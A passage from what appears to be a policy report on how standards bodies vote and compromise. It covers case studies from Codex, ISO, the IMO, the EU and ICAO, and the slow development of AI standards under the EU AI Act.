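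A process standard can be a reasonable choice even for people who want strict rules. The JRC asks for clear, verifiable requirements, but accepts that a standard may not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. A system that reads X-rays and one that screens job applicants need different thresholds. The JRC instead wants standards to set criteria for choosing a threshold and to require evidence that the choice was appropriate.

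*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares general risk management standards with the frontier AI safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company frameworks set concrete thresholds and specify what should happen when a model reaches them, but they often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is or how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards are stronger on this reasoning, but they are abstract and rarely cover testing by outsiders, and ISO's come up for review only every five years. The paper recommends combining the two. Developers would have to justify their thresholds, link them to the severity and likelihood of harm, and specify in advance what each result could lead to, including stopping development or withholding a release.

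The main safety problem with a process standard is that a developer can comply while using a lax threshold. Two companies could hold the same certificate when one would release a model that the other would hold back, and customers might take the certificate as proof that both companies' models are safe. In the example, a process standard would score 4.7 if every member made its developers meet that member's ideal level. But the members start from 0, so something is already stopping them from acting alone. If the obstacle is that careful companies lose business to careless ones, a process standard would not remove it.

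A weak international standard can also hinder stricter national rules. As Ward explains, WTO law presumes that a technical regulation based on a relevant international standard does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that goes further loses this protection and may have to justify its rule.

The gains for safety are mostly indirect. Written justifications let outsiders compare developers, and a developer whose threshold is far looser than its rivals' would have to defend it. Investigators would have records to examine after an accident. A regulator could later add its own limit to a process that companies already followed, which would be quicker than building the whole system at once.

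A process standard offers little protection if the developer can keep its threshold secret or change it after seeing the test results. A stronger standard would require the developer to set and publish the threshold before testing and let outsiders run the tests. Companies would probably resist these requirements too, so members would still have to bargain over strictness even if they chose a process over a limit. Where a standard needs a numerical limit, the members may have to vote, as the international food standards body, Codex Alimentarius, has done over disputed residue limits.

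## Majority voting, weighted voting and the right to opt out

Codex Alimentarius, the food standards body run by two UN agencies, settles nearly everything by consensus. But its member governments have voted on a few bitter disputes, so its records show what a vote changes. Its standards include maximum residue limits, which cap how much of a drug or pesticide may remain in food. A panel of scientists assesses the substance, a committee drafts a limit, and the draft moves through a series of steps until the full Commission adopts it at Step 8.

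If consensus fails, Codex can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast, with one vote per country. Wearne (2022), then the Commission's chairperson, told members before one contested session that only a proposal to skip steps in the procedure would need a two-thirds majority. Countries do not have to apply the standard. But the WTO's presumption in favour of international standards also covers Codex, so a government with a stricter rule may have to defend it with scientific evidence.

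### Three votes on growth promoters

In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered limits for five hormones that farmers give cattle to make them grow faster. It had rejected hormone limits in 1991. European countries had banned these hormones since 1988, in imported meat as well as their own. According to the meeting's report, some members wanted to adopt the limits at once, and others wanted to wait for a conference that the Europeans were organising for later that year. Spain, speaking for the EU, moved to adjourn the debate and lost by 28 votes to 31. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, a majority agreed, and the limits passed by 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions. If two countries had changed sides on the adjournment, the Commission would not have voted on the limits that year.

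The EU did not change its law. In October 1995 a British minister said that Codex limits did not bind members and that the ban still applied (Hansard, 1995). The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO, which ruled in 1998 that the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban despite American sanctions worth about $117 million a year. EUbusiness (2009) reported that the United States agreed that year not to impose new sanctions, in return for the EU opening an import quota of 45,000 tonnes for beef from cattle raised without the hormones. The ban was still in force in August 2025, 30 years after the vote, when the European Commission called its food rules a "clear red line" in trade talks, according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025).

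Ractopamine, a feed additive that keeps pigs lean, split the Commission in much the same way. Members failed to agree on limits in 2010 and had another long dispute in 2011 (University of Reading, 2011). In 2012 Ghana asked for a vote, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). This time the EU wanted a secret ballot, although its observer had complained in 1995 that secrecy cast doubt on the value of Codex standards. Members approved the secret ballot by 92 to 41 and agreed to proceed to a vote by 68 to 64. They adopted the limits by 69 to 67, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. Seven members abstained, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

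The EU again kept its ban, which dated from 1996 and covered all such growth promoters. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a draft statement for EU ministers, also asked for stronger checks on meat from countries that allow the drug. The Council's *Ractopamine* (2012) lists China among the other opponents. China still bans the drug too, even though it agreed to a joint risk assessment in its 2020 trade agreement with the United States.

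Taiwan, which is not a member of Codex, ended its ban on ractopamine in imported meat in January 2021 after trade talks with the United States, over the objections of several mayors, according to Food Safety News' *Selling pork with ractopamine was supposed to be easier* (2021). Under a trade deal reported in *U.S. Pork Gains Major Taiwan Trade Access* (2026), it will now follow the Codex limit for pork. American pressure was probably the main reason for these changes, but the Codex vote had given the two governments a limit they could agree on.

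The most recent contested vote on a Codex limit appears to be the November 2023 vote on zilpaterol, another growth promoter. In 2012 the EU opposed even asking scientists to assess the drug, arguing that the work would be wasted because the EU would block consensus on any limit. The Codex Commission went ahead with the request. In 2022, members voted to move the limits to Step 5 but refused to let them skip to the final step (University of Reading, 2022).

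Leprêtre (2024) describes the last round, before which the chairperson had consulted nearly 90 members in search of a compromise. Almost everyone accepted the scientific assessment, so the dispute was about whether an international body should endorse growth promoters at all. Britain, with China's support, proposed a footnote under which meat produced with them should be traded only by mutual agreement. Lawyers advised against it, and some members feared it would create "second class standards". The Commission then voted by show of hands, 86 to 51 to advance the limits and 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time.

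None of the three limits would have passed at ISO, where a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. Opponents cast 47% of the votes in 1995, 49% in 2012 and 36% in 2023.

### What Codex gained and lost

The votes ended disputes that might otherwise have gone on indefinitely. A limit for rBST, a hormone that increases milk production, reached the final step in 1995, the same year as the beef hormones. It was still there in 2015, when members held another long debate and again failed to agree, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). But Codex was still slow even with voting, because members treat a vote as a last resort. Zilpaterol took 11 years from the argument over whether to assess it.

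It is less clear that the votes reduced compliance with Codex standards. The EU had banned these drugs years before it lost the votes, and it would have kept its bans even if the Codex Commission had continued negotiating. It would have accepted only a text that nobody else needed. A standard that the EU ignored was still useful to some developing countries, which wanted the zilpaterol limit so that they could check imported meat, even where their own farmers could not use the drug.

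The vote damaged the Commission's standing with the losing side. In a 2012 statement, reproduced in 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the EU said that standards must be "universally accepted" to be universally applicable. The draft for EU ministers proposed dropping work early when consensus looked impossible, suspending any draft that reached the last step without consensus, and, at the suggestion of some delegations, requiring a large majority if a vote was unavoidable. The first two changes would have come close to giving the EU a veto. The United States, which had won, also said that votes should be a rare exception. It had lost a vote itself when the Commission adopted one set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's record, the United States protested that members had not had the chance to consider the effect on their laws.

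The damage did not spread to the rest of Codex's work. Leprêtre (2025) reports that the Commission approved about 800 new or revised texts in November 2025 without voting on any of them. It adopted another batch in July 2026. Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* describes only one vote, a secret ballot on whether Spain or South Korea should host the fish committee. Countries that dislike a text usually record a reservation. In 2025 Egypt, India and Russia did so over a limit for lead in dried herbs, and the EU over whether the best grade of fresh dates may include 1% decayed fruit. A reservation doesn't change the text, but the standard is voluntary, so the country doesn't have to follow it.

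### Office Open XML: a ballot that changed its mind

In late 2006 the industry association Ecma International submitted Office Open XML, the file format of Microsoft Office, to ISO and IEC for fast-track approval. The text ran to some 6,000 pages, and ISO and IEC had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument. When the ballot closed in September 2007, 53% of the participating members that voted were in favour, well short of the required two thirds, and 26% of all votes were against, just over the limit.

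The rules allowed a second attempt to pass the draft. Delegates met for five days in February 2008 to consider about a thousand proposed changes, far too many to discuss individually, so they settled most of them in a single block vote. Countries then had a month to change their votes, and enough did for the draft to pass, with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but the ISO and IEC management boards rejected the appeals in August, and the standard was published in November.

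The process took about two years, which is fast for a text of that length. Those who lost the vote could easily ignore the result and keep using OpenDocument. Most offices used Microsoft's format because they already had its software, and Microsoft never fully moved to the strict version of the standard. Office still saves files by default in a "transitional" version that the committee included for older documents.

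Voting also gave both sides a reason to recruit voters. Sweden's standards body threw out its own yes vote after finding that one participant had voted more than once, and Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered business partners incentives to join the Swedish committee. Companies with a large stake in an AI standard could afford to offer similar incentives. Recruiting extra participants should help less under the IETF's rough consensus.

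### Shipping: when silence counts as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopts amendments to its pollution treaty, MARPOL, by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. Amendments to the treaty's technical annexes then go through tacit acceptance. The IMO sets a period of at least ten months, after which an amendment counts as accepted unless a third of the parties, or parties whose fleets make up half the world's merchant tonnage, have objected. It enters into force six months later, at least 16 months after the vote.

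Before the IMO used tacit acceptance, an amendment took effect only after enough governments had sent in their acceptances. The IMO adopted several sets of amendments to its 1960 convention on safety at sea, and none received enough. Most of the governments that hadn't accepted had probably not refused and simply hadn't done the paperwork. Under tacit acceptance, slow governments no longer hold up an amendment, because it is blocked only if many governments actively object.

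A party that objects does not have to apply the amendment to its own ships. But those ships call at foreign ports, and MARPOL requires port states to treat the ships of non-parties no more favourably than others. A shipowner from an objecting country would therefore still face the rule abroad, so opting out gains a government little.

That helps explain the fight over the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limit. The IMO approved the draft in April 2025 and called a special session in October to adopt it. The United States threatened countries that supported it with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) says that a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the launch. The group did so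 by winning a majority vote to adjourn for a year, a manoeuvre that European states, then on the opposing side, had tried without success in another body in 1995. Since a majority voted to adjourn, the draft almost certainly lacked the two-thirds majority needed for adoption.

IMO (2025) said members would use the year to work towards consensus. The delay pushed the earliest possible start to March 2028 (DNV, *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*, 2025). In spring 2026 the IMO set up a working group to bring the sides together (IMO, *MEPC 84th session*, 2026). The group finished on 27 November without an agreed text. Most of the states that spoke still backed the framework, but opponents would not let the group formally recognise a summary of the informal talks (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026). Three days later, Ship & Bunker's *No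 Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that some delegations had begun to argue that MARPOL's rules on air pollution could not include compulsory payments at all.

The session that could have adopted the framework never reconvened. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed a handful of countries for holding up a design that most supported. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended not holding a vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work such as writing guidelines and setting up verification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

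On 4 December the committee instead approved an outline for a new text, to be negotiated in April 2027. The framework had two levels of emissions targets, with a higher charge for ships that missed both. The outline starts with one level and splits it in two later, but the date and targets are still to be decided. Ships would have to comply from 2030. They could also comply by investing in clean shipping projects and keeping the returns, so a company might profit from missing its target. Tonga warned that the paper was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session", and Carbon Brief saw no guarantee that even the weaker text would win enough votes.

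Although the IMO has a voting rule and a fast way of bringing amendments into force, in 20 months it has gone from an approved draft to an outline of a weaker one. Dominguez may be right that a rule needs the cooperation of the countries that will run it, but the opponents have given up little in return for the extra time. The case suggests that a vote may not stop a determined minority from delaying a rule.

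### Where the losers comply

EU governments regularly outvote one another on matters that cost money, and the outvoted governments then apply the result. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, moved much single-market law from unanimous to qualified majority voting, which gives larger countries' votes more weight. Political scientists have used the change to test whether majority voting speeds up decisions.

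In 2000 Heiner Schulz and Thomas König found that European Commission proposals from 1984 to 1995 became law faster where ministers could decide by qualified majority, and more slowly where the European Parliament had a larger role. Jonathan Golub, who studied the speed of EU decisions in 1999, later criticised the statistics that this kind of research relied on. The usual model assumes that a voting rule has the same effect throughout a proposal's life, so it gets the size of the effect wrong if majority voting mainly helps in the first months, before only the hardest disputes are left.

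Governments chose which subjects to move to majority voting, and they probably chose ones on which they already mostly agreed, so those proposals might have passed more quickly under any rule. No model completely removes this problem. The direction of the finding is still believable, particularly because ministers pass most laws without anyone voting against, and the possibility of a vote seems to have more effect than the vote itself.

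EU members comply because they would lose more by refusing. The EU's Court of Justice can fine them, and refusing would put at risk hundreds of other laws that they want other members to obey. The EU fits Maggi and Morelli's model, in which stable partners make many decisions together and expect to keep doing so, but few other international bodies do.

### What losing costs

| Decision | Share of votes against | Time taken | What the losers did |
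|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, beef hormones, 1995 | 47% | Four years after the first refusal | The EU kept its ban |
| Codex, ractopamine, 2012 | 49% | Two years at the final step | The EU and China kept their bans |
| Codex, zilpaterol, 2023 | 36% | Eleven years after the dispute over assessing it | The EU kept its general ban on growth promoters |
| ISO/IEC, Office Open XML, 2008 | 14% | About two years after submission | Four countries appealed and lost |
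| IMO, Net-Zero Framework | No vote on adoption | Not adopted 20 months after approval | Opponents secured two postponements |

A government that loses a vote weighs the consequences of following the rule against those of ignoring it. Allowing hormone-treated beef would have required the EU to override its own public on food safety, while the sanctions were trivial relative to its economy. The EU could tolerate losing, so the vote went ahead and changed nothing in Europe. Shipowners could not ignore a carbon charge that applied in foreign ports, so opponents of the framework concentrated on preventing the vote.

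The claim that voting gains speed but loses adherence is therefore too simple. Votes were fairly quick when being outvoted had minor consequences for a state. Outvoted states adhered poorly, but they would have done so without a vote too. When being outvoted would have had serious consequences, the IMO could not bring the matter to a vote. Only the EU achieved both speed and compliance when the stakes for states were high, and its members had agreed by treaty that they would sometimes be outvoted.

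Weighted voting is meant to prevent this by giving more votes to the members whose refusal would do most damage. If the EU and China had held votes in proportion to the meat they eat, the ractopamine limit would surely have failed, and Codex would not have adopted a standard that such large markets reject. Choosing the weights is difficult. At the IMO, ships count towards blocking an amendment under the country where they are registered, so Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have far more weight than most of the countries that build, own or fuel the ships. For frontier AI, weighting by computing power or by the number of leading developers would let the United States and China block everything. Weighting by population would help China and India and give the United States about 4% of the votes, which it would hardly accept.

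### When an opt-out helps

An opt-out lets a body adopt standards by vote without forcing outvoted members to either comply or contest the decision. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has worked this way since the 1940s. Its Council, a few dozen states elected by the full membership, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. They take effect unless a majority of all member states disapprove. A state that cannot or will not comply must notify ICAO how its practice differs from the standard, and ICAO tells the other members.

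The notice matters because other states act on it. Under the aviation treaty, countries must recognise each other's aircraft and crew certificates only if these were issued under standards at least as high as ICAO's. A country that falls too far below those standards may find that its airlines cannot fly where they want to. Most governments therefore have a reason to comply however they voted. Some states fail to report their differences, but a minority still has little reason to block a standard that it can openly depart from.

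Opting out does more harm when the benefit of complying goes mainly to other countries. Suppose 20 countries adopt a safety rule, and each one that complies gives up 3 units and provides a benefit of 1 unit to every country, itself included. If all comply, each ends up with 20 − 3 = 17. A country that opts out gives up nothing and still gets 19 from the others, so it is better off by 2. Every country has this reason to opt out, including those that voted for the rule, and if they all do, they get nothing.

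The rule holds if a country loses more than 2 by opting out, for example because the others restrict its exports. Aviation and shipping both have such a penalty, because planes and ships have to land or dock somewhere, and the country where they arrive can inspect them. Codex has no penalty for a country that keeps a stricter rule, and doesn't need one, because Europe's ban does not make anyone else's meat less safe.

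A shared method for testing AI models resembles an ICAO standard in some ways, because a developer that uses it can have its results accepted in other countries and so gets much of the benefit itself. A two-thirds vote with a duty to declare differences would suit such a method, and outsiders would learn from the declarations which governments let their developers test differently, and how. A threshold for halting a release looks more like the example of the 20 countries, because people everywhere share the benefit. If the country that is home to the leading developers opts out, most of that benefit is lost, as in the earlier calculations on strictness and coverage.

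Access to foreign markets could take the place of access to ports only if the developer needs those markets enough. The American companies that signed the EU's code of practice evidently thought the European market was worth some trouble. But a developer can train and use a dangerous model without selling it abroad, whereas a ship has to dock to deliver its cargo.

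## How long AI standards have taken so far

SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee for AI standards, had published 44 documents by July 2026 and was working on another 48, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office. The committee has published about five a year since it began in 2017. Each document can still take years, however, and much of the work closest to frontier AI is unfinished.

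### The international standards

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 23894, its guidance on managing AI risk, in February 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI, in December 2023. The committee dates from 2017, so each standard took at most about six years, and probably less. Both had a head start, because ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general standard on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 follows the template ISO uses for all its management standards. Neither prescribes a test or a limit, so the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while ISO/IEC 42001 was still a draft, did not make the work obsolete.

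ISO/IEC 27090, a security standard from the neighbouring committee SC 27, gives guidance on attacks against AI systems. Work began in 2022 and had reached the final-draft stage by mid-2026, according to ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a specialist's blog post. Under the time limit ISO introduced in October 2026, a project that slow would need roughly all of its 12-month extension to avoid cancellation.

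The blogger also complains that the text concentrates on deliberate attacks. It has little on accidents, design flaws or harm to people outside the organisation that owns the system, although some of these risks were predictable in 2022. The post doesn't explain the narrow focus, but it may be because a committee sets a document's scope when it accepts the project. If the document then takes four years, its scope is four years old on publication.

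For frontier models, the testing series ISO/IEC 42119 matters most. Two parts, an overview of AI testing and a part on verification and validation, were close to publication in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). SC 42 and its partners were still writing the other two, one on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and one on judging text produced by generative models. The series has been slow even though all four parts are Technical Specifications, which need the votes of only two thirds of participating members. In July 2026 Luxembourg's data sheet still listed it as in development.

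Even definitions have taken years to update. SC 42 published its standard on AI terms in 2022. Its members approved an amendment to cover generative AI in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, with comments still to resolve. By then the committee was already planning another amendment for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. Commercial rivalry is an unlikely reason for the delay, since few companies stand to gain or lose much from a definition.

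### Two missed deadlines in Europe

The European standards for the AI Act have had legal deadlines. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked them to deliver standards by April 2025 in ten areas, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. The EU was still negotiating the Act at that point and did not publish it in the Official Journal until July 2024.

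In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays. By April 2025 they expected to deliver the standards in 2026, Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, and the Commission was considering stopgap guidance for companies.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the earlier request. It kept the ten areas, matched the requirements to the final law and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. None of the requested drafts had yet gone out for public comment, so the deadline was impossible to meet. The committee's secretariat seems to have understood the deadline as August 2026. It gave that date in a September 2025 presentation to national officials, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The European Parliament's research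 service uses the 2025 date and counts both that deadline and the original one as missed.

The original timetable was also ambitious, allowing 23 months for standards in ten areas of a new field, when the average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' report on the Commission's October 2026 proposal. JTC 21 missed the Commission's deadline but was not slow by the usual pace of European standards.

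### Cutting steps in October 2025

The technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's work intervened twice in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September they froze new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, so that experts would concentrate on the overdue ones. In mid-October they adopted two stronger measures, set out in ETUC's newsletter and in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*:

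- A draft that won a positive vote at public enquiry, the stage at which anyone can comment through a national standards body, could go straight to publication without a final vote.
- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then return them to the working groups "for information and final comments".

The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

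CEN's rules already let a draft skip the final vote under certain conditions. Members are advised in the rules to vote yes at the enquiry only if they could accept the draft without the changes they request. The October decision made this advice more important, because JTC 21 would hold any comments on a draft that skipped the final vote until the next version. A country that voted yes while pointing out an error could then see the error published. Countries decided once instead of twice, but a draft still needed the same majority.

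Giving six drafts to a small group was a bigger departure from normal practice. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several of the key people involved opposed the move. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reported that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CMS says the drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement was proving difficult. People also disagree about these subjects for reasons other than engineering, so it matters who writes the first version, since everyone else would be commenting on a nearly finished text.

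CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that every country could still comment and vote at the enquiry. The committee's chair took the objections into account in drawing up a plan to carry out the measures.

### EN 18286, the first to finish

EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry. The working group had unanimously agreed on its draft on 14 October 2025, as the boards were meeting to adopt their measures. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Since then, companies that follow the standard have been presumed to comply with the Act's rules on quality management.

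EN 18286 very probably went through a final vote. Its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a vote for formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. The text also changed after the enquiry. The published scope states that the standard is mainly for organisations placing high-risk systems on the market, a statement missing from the scope of the October 2025 draft. If the draft had skipped the vote, JTC 21 would have left such changes for the next version. The month between 11 June and adoption does not show whether there was a vote, because under CEN's procedures the next step comes one month after either a successful vote or a decision to skip it.

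The unanimous agreement and the citation were exactly a year apart, and the year divides up as follows.

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Submission and public enquiry | 14 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 100 |
| Answering comments, revision and final vote | 22 January to 11 June 2026 | 140 |
| Finishing and adoption | 11 June to 12 July 2026 | 31 |
| Publication and the Commission's decision to cite | 12 July to 14 October 2026 | 94 |

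The drafters had no disagreements left to resolve, but the draft still took a year to gain legal effect. National standards bodies may have objected to parts of it at the enquiry. The whole process took almost 41 months from the Commission's first request.

### The other requested standards

The rest were at very different stages in December 2025, according to ETUC.

| Subject | Draft | Position in December 2025 |
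|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Working through more than 400 reconsideration requests |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry expected in January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry expected in February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry expected by February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Under rewriting after a review by the Commission |
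| Bias | prEN 18283 | No working draft yet |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | No working draft yet |

In October 2026, a year after the October 2025 measures, all of the delayed drafts were still in development, and most looked set to miss the target of the last quarter of 2026. The risk management group had aimed to finish its draft by mid-December 2025, but the German edition for comment, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated June 2026. DIN has since marked that edition as withdrawn, which may be routine. By July the committee had also reorganised the work on trustworthiness, with separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight.

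### A law that waited for its standards

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Companies could have complied without standards, but each would have had to work out for itself what the Act's general wording required, with no assurance that a regulator would agree.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would have delayed the high-risk rules until standards and other support were available, or until a cut-off date at the latest. Companies that wanted the rules to start later would have had a reason to prefer slow standards, and some of those companies had people on the committee. There is no evidence that anyone would have stalled on purpose. The European Parliament and the member states dropped the link to standards and set fixed dates.

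Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU (2026) followed on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces it. That was six days before the first of the delayed duties would have started. Duties for AI in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI built into regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year late.

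Missing standards were one of several causes of the delay. According to the law's recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), late standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment had together made compliance "heavier than expected". Some governments had not set up their authorities in time, which a faster standards committee would not have fixed. Legislators postponed the law that relies on the standards, so a standard published in 2027 may still arrive in time, even though it is two years behind the original request.

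### Who writes the drafts

In the summer of 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the process for developing AI standards is open, inclusive and accountable. The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that says a few large companies dominate the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of the consultants taking part, and the minutes and working documents.

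The European Commission said in its reply of 12 February 2026 that it did not know the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each person, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing other participants' identities or affiliations without consent. A survey by the committee's task group on inclusiveness found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half the experts, but the results are on the same internal platform. The survey counted experts and did not measure the gap in hours between those from companies and those from civil society.

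The Commission also argued that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the public's right to see the law does not cover drafts or minutes. It rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, arguing that they would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider and that the committee needs those people's knowledge. That is a fair reason to let them be members, but not to keep affiliations secret.

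In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for its detailed response and for letting her office inspect documents. On 27 November 2026, however, she asked it to make the development of AI standards more transparent. The October measures strengthen the case for this, because the drafters' employers matter more when a few people finish a draft on behalf of hundreds. Publishing a list of names and affiliations would take very little time, so it need not slow the work.

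### Where the time went

Some of the delay came from the law. For its first 14 months, the request was based on a proposal that legislators were still changing, and the revised request came 11 months after the final text was published. But the Commission said in 2025 that the standards' scope and technical content should stay the same, so the committee did not have to start again. By late 2025, more than a year after publication of the final text, two subjects still had no working draft.

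A shortage of qualified people probably explains more of the delay. In September 2025, the committee's secretariat told national officials that high interest had brought in many experts who were new to writing standards. Two months later, at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission attributed the delays largely to a lack of technical expertise. These accounts are compatible, because although about 200 people registered for the meeting, few people anywhere know both machine learning and European product law and can also draft a clause that an auditor can check. The newsletter's entry on datasets asked for more contributions, and AFNOR, the French standards body, was preparing EU-funded training for committee members.

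The available experts were also spread thinly. Luxembourg's data sheet lists 35 documents in development at JTC 21 in July 2026, including guidance on ethics training and a standard for measuring environmental impact. The committee chose this workload itself. The freeze of September 2025 came more than two years after the Commission's request.

Drafting was hard partly because these standards need to be more exact than most AI guidance. The Commission checks that the wording of each one leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and that its tests are reproducible and can show objectively that a system meets the legal requirement. Researchers do not yet have tests like that for many properties of AI systems. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and their main concerns were how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure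 and scope.

Handling comments took a lot of time too. The risk management group had more than 400 requests to look again at points it had already considered. By November 2025 it had finished the definitions and general requirements but was still working on the risk management process clause. To save time, it had set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks, which it planned to take up in 2026. The committee's new calendar set a strict time limit for each round of comments.

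Voting could not have caused either missed deadline, because both deadlines passed before any requested draft reached public enquiry, the first stage at which countries vote on a text.

The Commission's legal assessment added time both before the enquiry and after adoption. The cybersecurity group finished aligning its draft with the other groups' work in the autumn of 2025 and sent it to the Commission for a preview. The Commission listed improvements the draft needed before it could support the law, and the group began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission has since said that it will assess every requested standard before the enquiry. This delays the enquiry, but it should prevent the worse outcome of the committee spending another year finishing a text that the Commission then refuses to cite. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption.

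European courts are partly responsible for this scrutiny. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor closely how they are made. The Commission responded by tightening its checks, partly to avoid legal challenges. In Simcoe's study of the IETF, standards that companies cared about took longer than documents they could ignore. Legal force seems to slow standards in Europe too, although there the regulator's caution adds to any delay caused by rivalry between companies.

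A few delays had more ordinary causes. In November 2025, ISO/IEC 12792, on how to describe an AI system's transparency, was ready for publication, but what ETUC called "important administrative delays" held it up. It was published soon afterwards.

### How much the decision rule explains

At CEN and CENELEC, no country had a veto, and votes were weighted by country size. Reformers of consensus bodies usually ask for rules like these. The AI standards were still slow, which suggests that voting rules were not the main obstacle.

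EN 18286 took 1,241 days from the first request to the citation, and 240 of those days fell between the working group's agreement and the end of the final vote. Even if CEN and CENELEC had abolished both votes and ignored every comment, they would have saved at most about a fifth of the time. The real saving would have been smaller, because someone would still have had to check and correct the text.

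Seeking consensus during drafting did slow the work, as the secretariat acknowledged while arguing that consensus was crucial to the quality of the standards. A working group could have dismissed many of the 400 reconsideration requests by majority vote. The time saved would have depended on how many requests pointed out real faults, which the group could learn only by reading them. Voting would also have risked letting the side that sent more people win, because the experts in a working group are volunteers. Companies responded to that incentive when Microsoft sought approval for its file format.

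The small drafting group was the closest thing to a test of whether less consensus speeds up the work, and it did not deliver standards within a year. This is only weak evidence that less consensus doesn't help, because the group received the most delayed drafts, which were presumably also the hardest, and each draft still had to pass through the working groups, the Commission's assessment and a public enquiry. The group may also have saved months that outsiders can't see. Still, the result suggests that removing most people from the drafting was not enough.

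It is harder to say why the drafts on datasets and bias were so late. CMS blames the difficulty of reaching consensus, and people do disagree about what counts as an unfair outcome. But a group that cannot agree usually has a draft to disagree about, and these groups had none to circulate two and a half years after the request. The call for more contributions suggests that too few people were working on the drafts. Both explanations could be true, since a dispute over basic concepts can stop a group from producing a draft.

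The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 did not have to wait for a European law or pass a Commission assessment, but it still took about four years to reach its final draft. That is longer than EN 18286 took from request to citation. The two cases are too different to measure the effect of any single cause, but several years appears to be normal for a new AI standard under either international or European rules.

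The Commission holds the strongest veto in the European process because it decides whether to cite a standard, and changing how countries vote would not alter that. Under Article 41 of the Act, it can also bypass the committee by writing its own "common specifications", which companies could follow in place of a missing or deficient standard. Farrell and Simcoe argued that a deadline speeds up a committee if someone else will decide once the deadline passes. In February 2026, long after both deadlines had passed, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to use its Article 41 power and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. JTC 21 could therefore miss its deadlines without losing control of the text, and the main consequence was that the law's dates were pushed back.

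## What "fast enough" means for evaluations and risk thresholds

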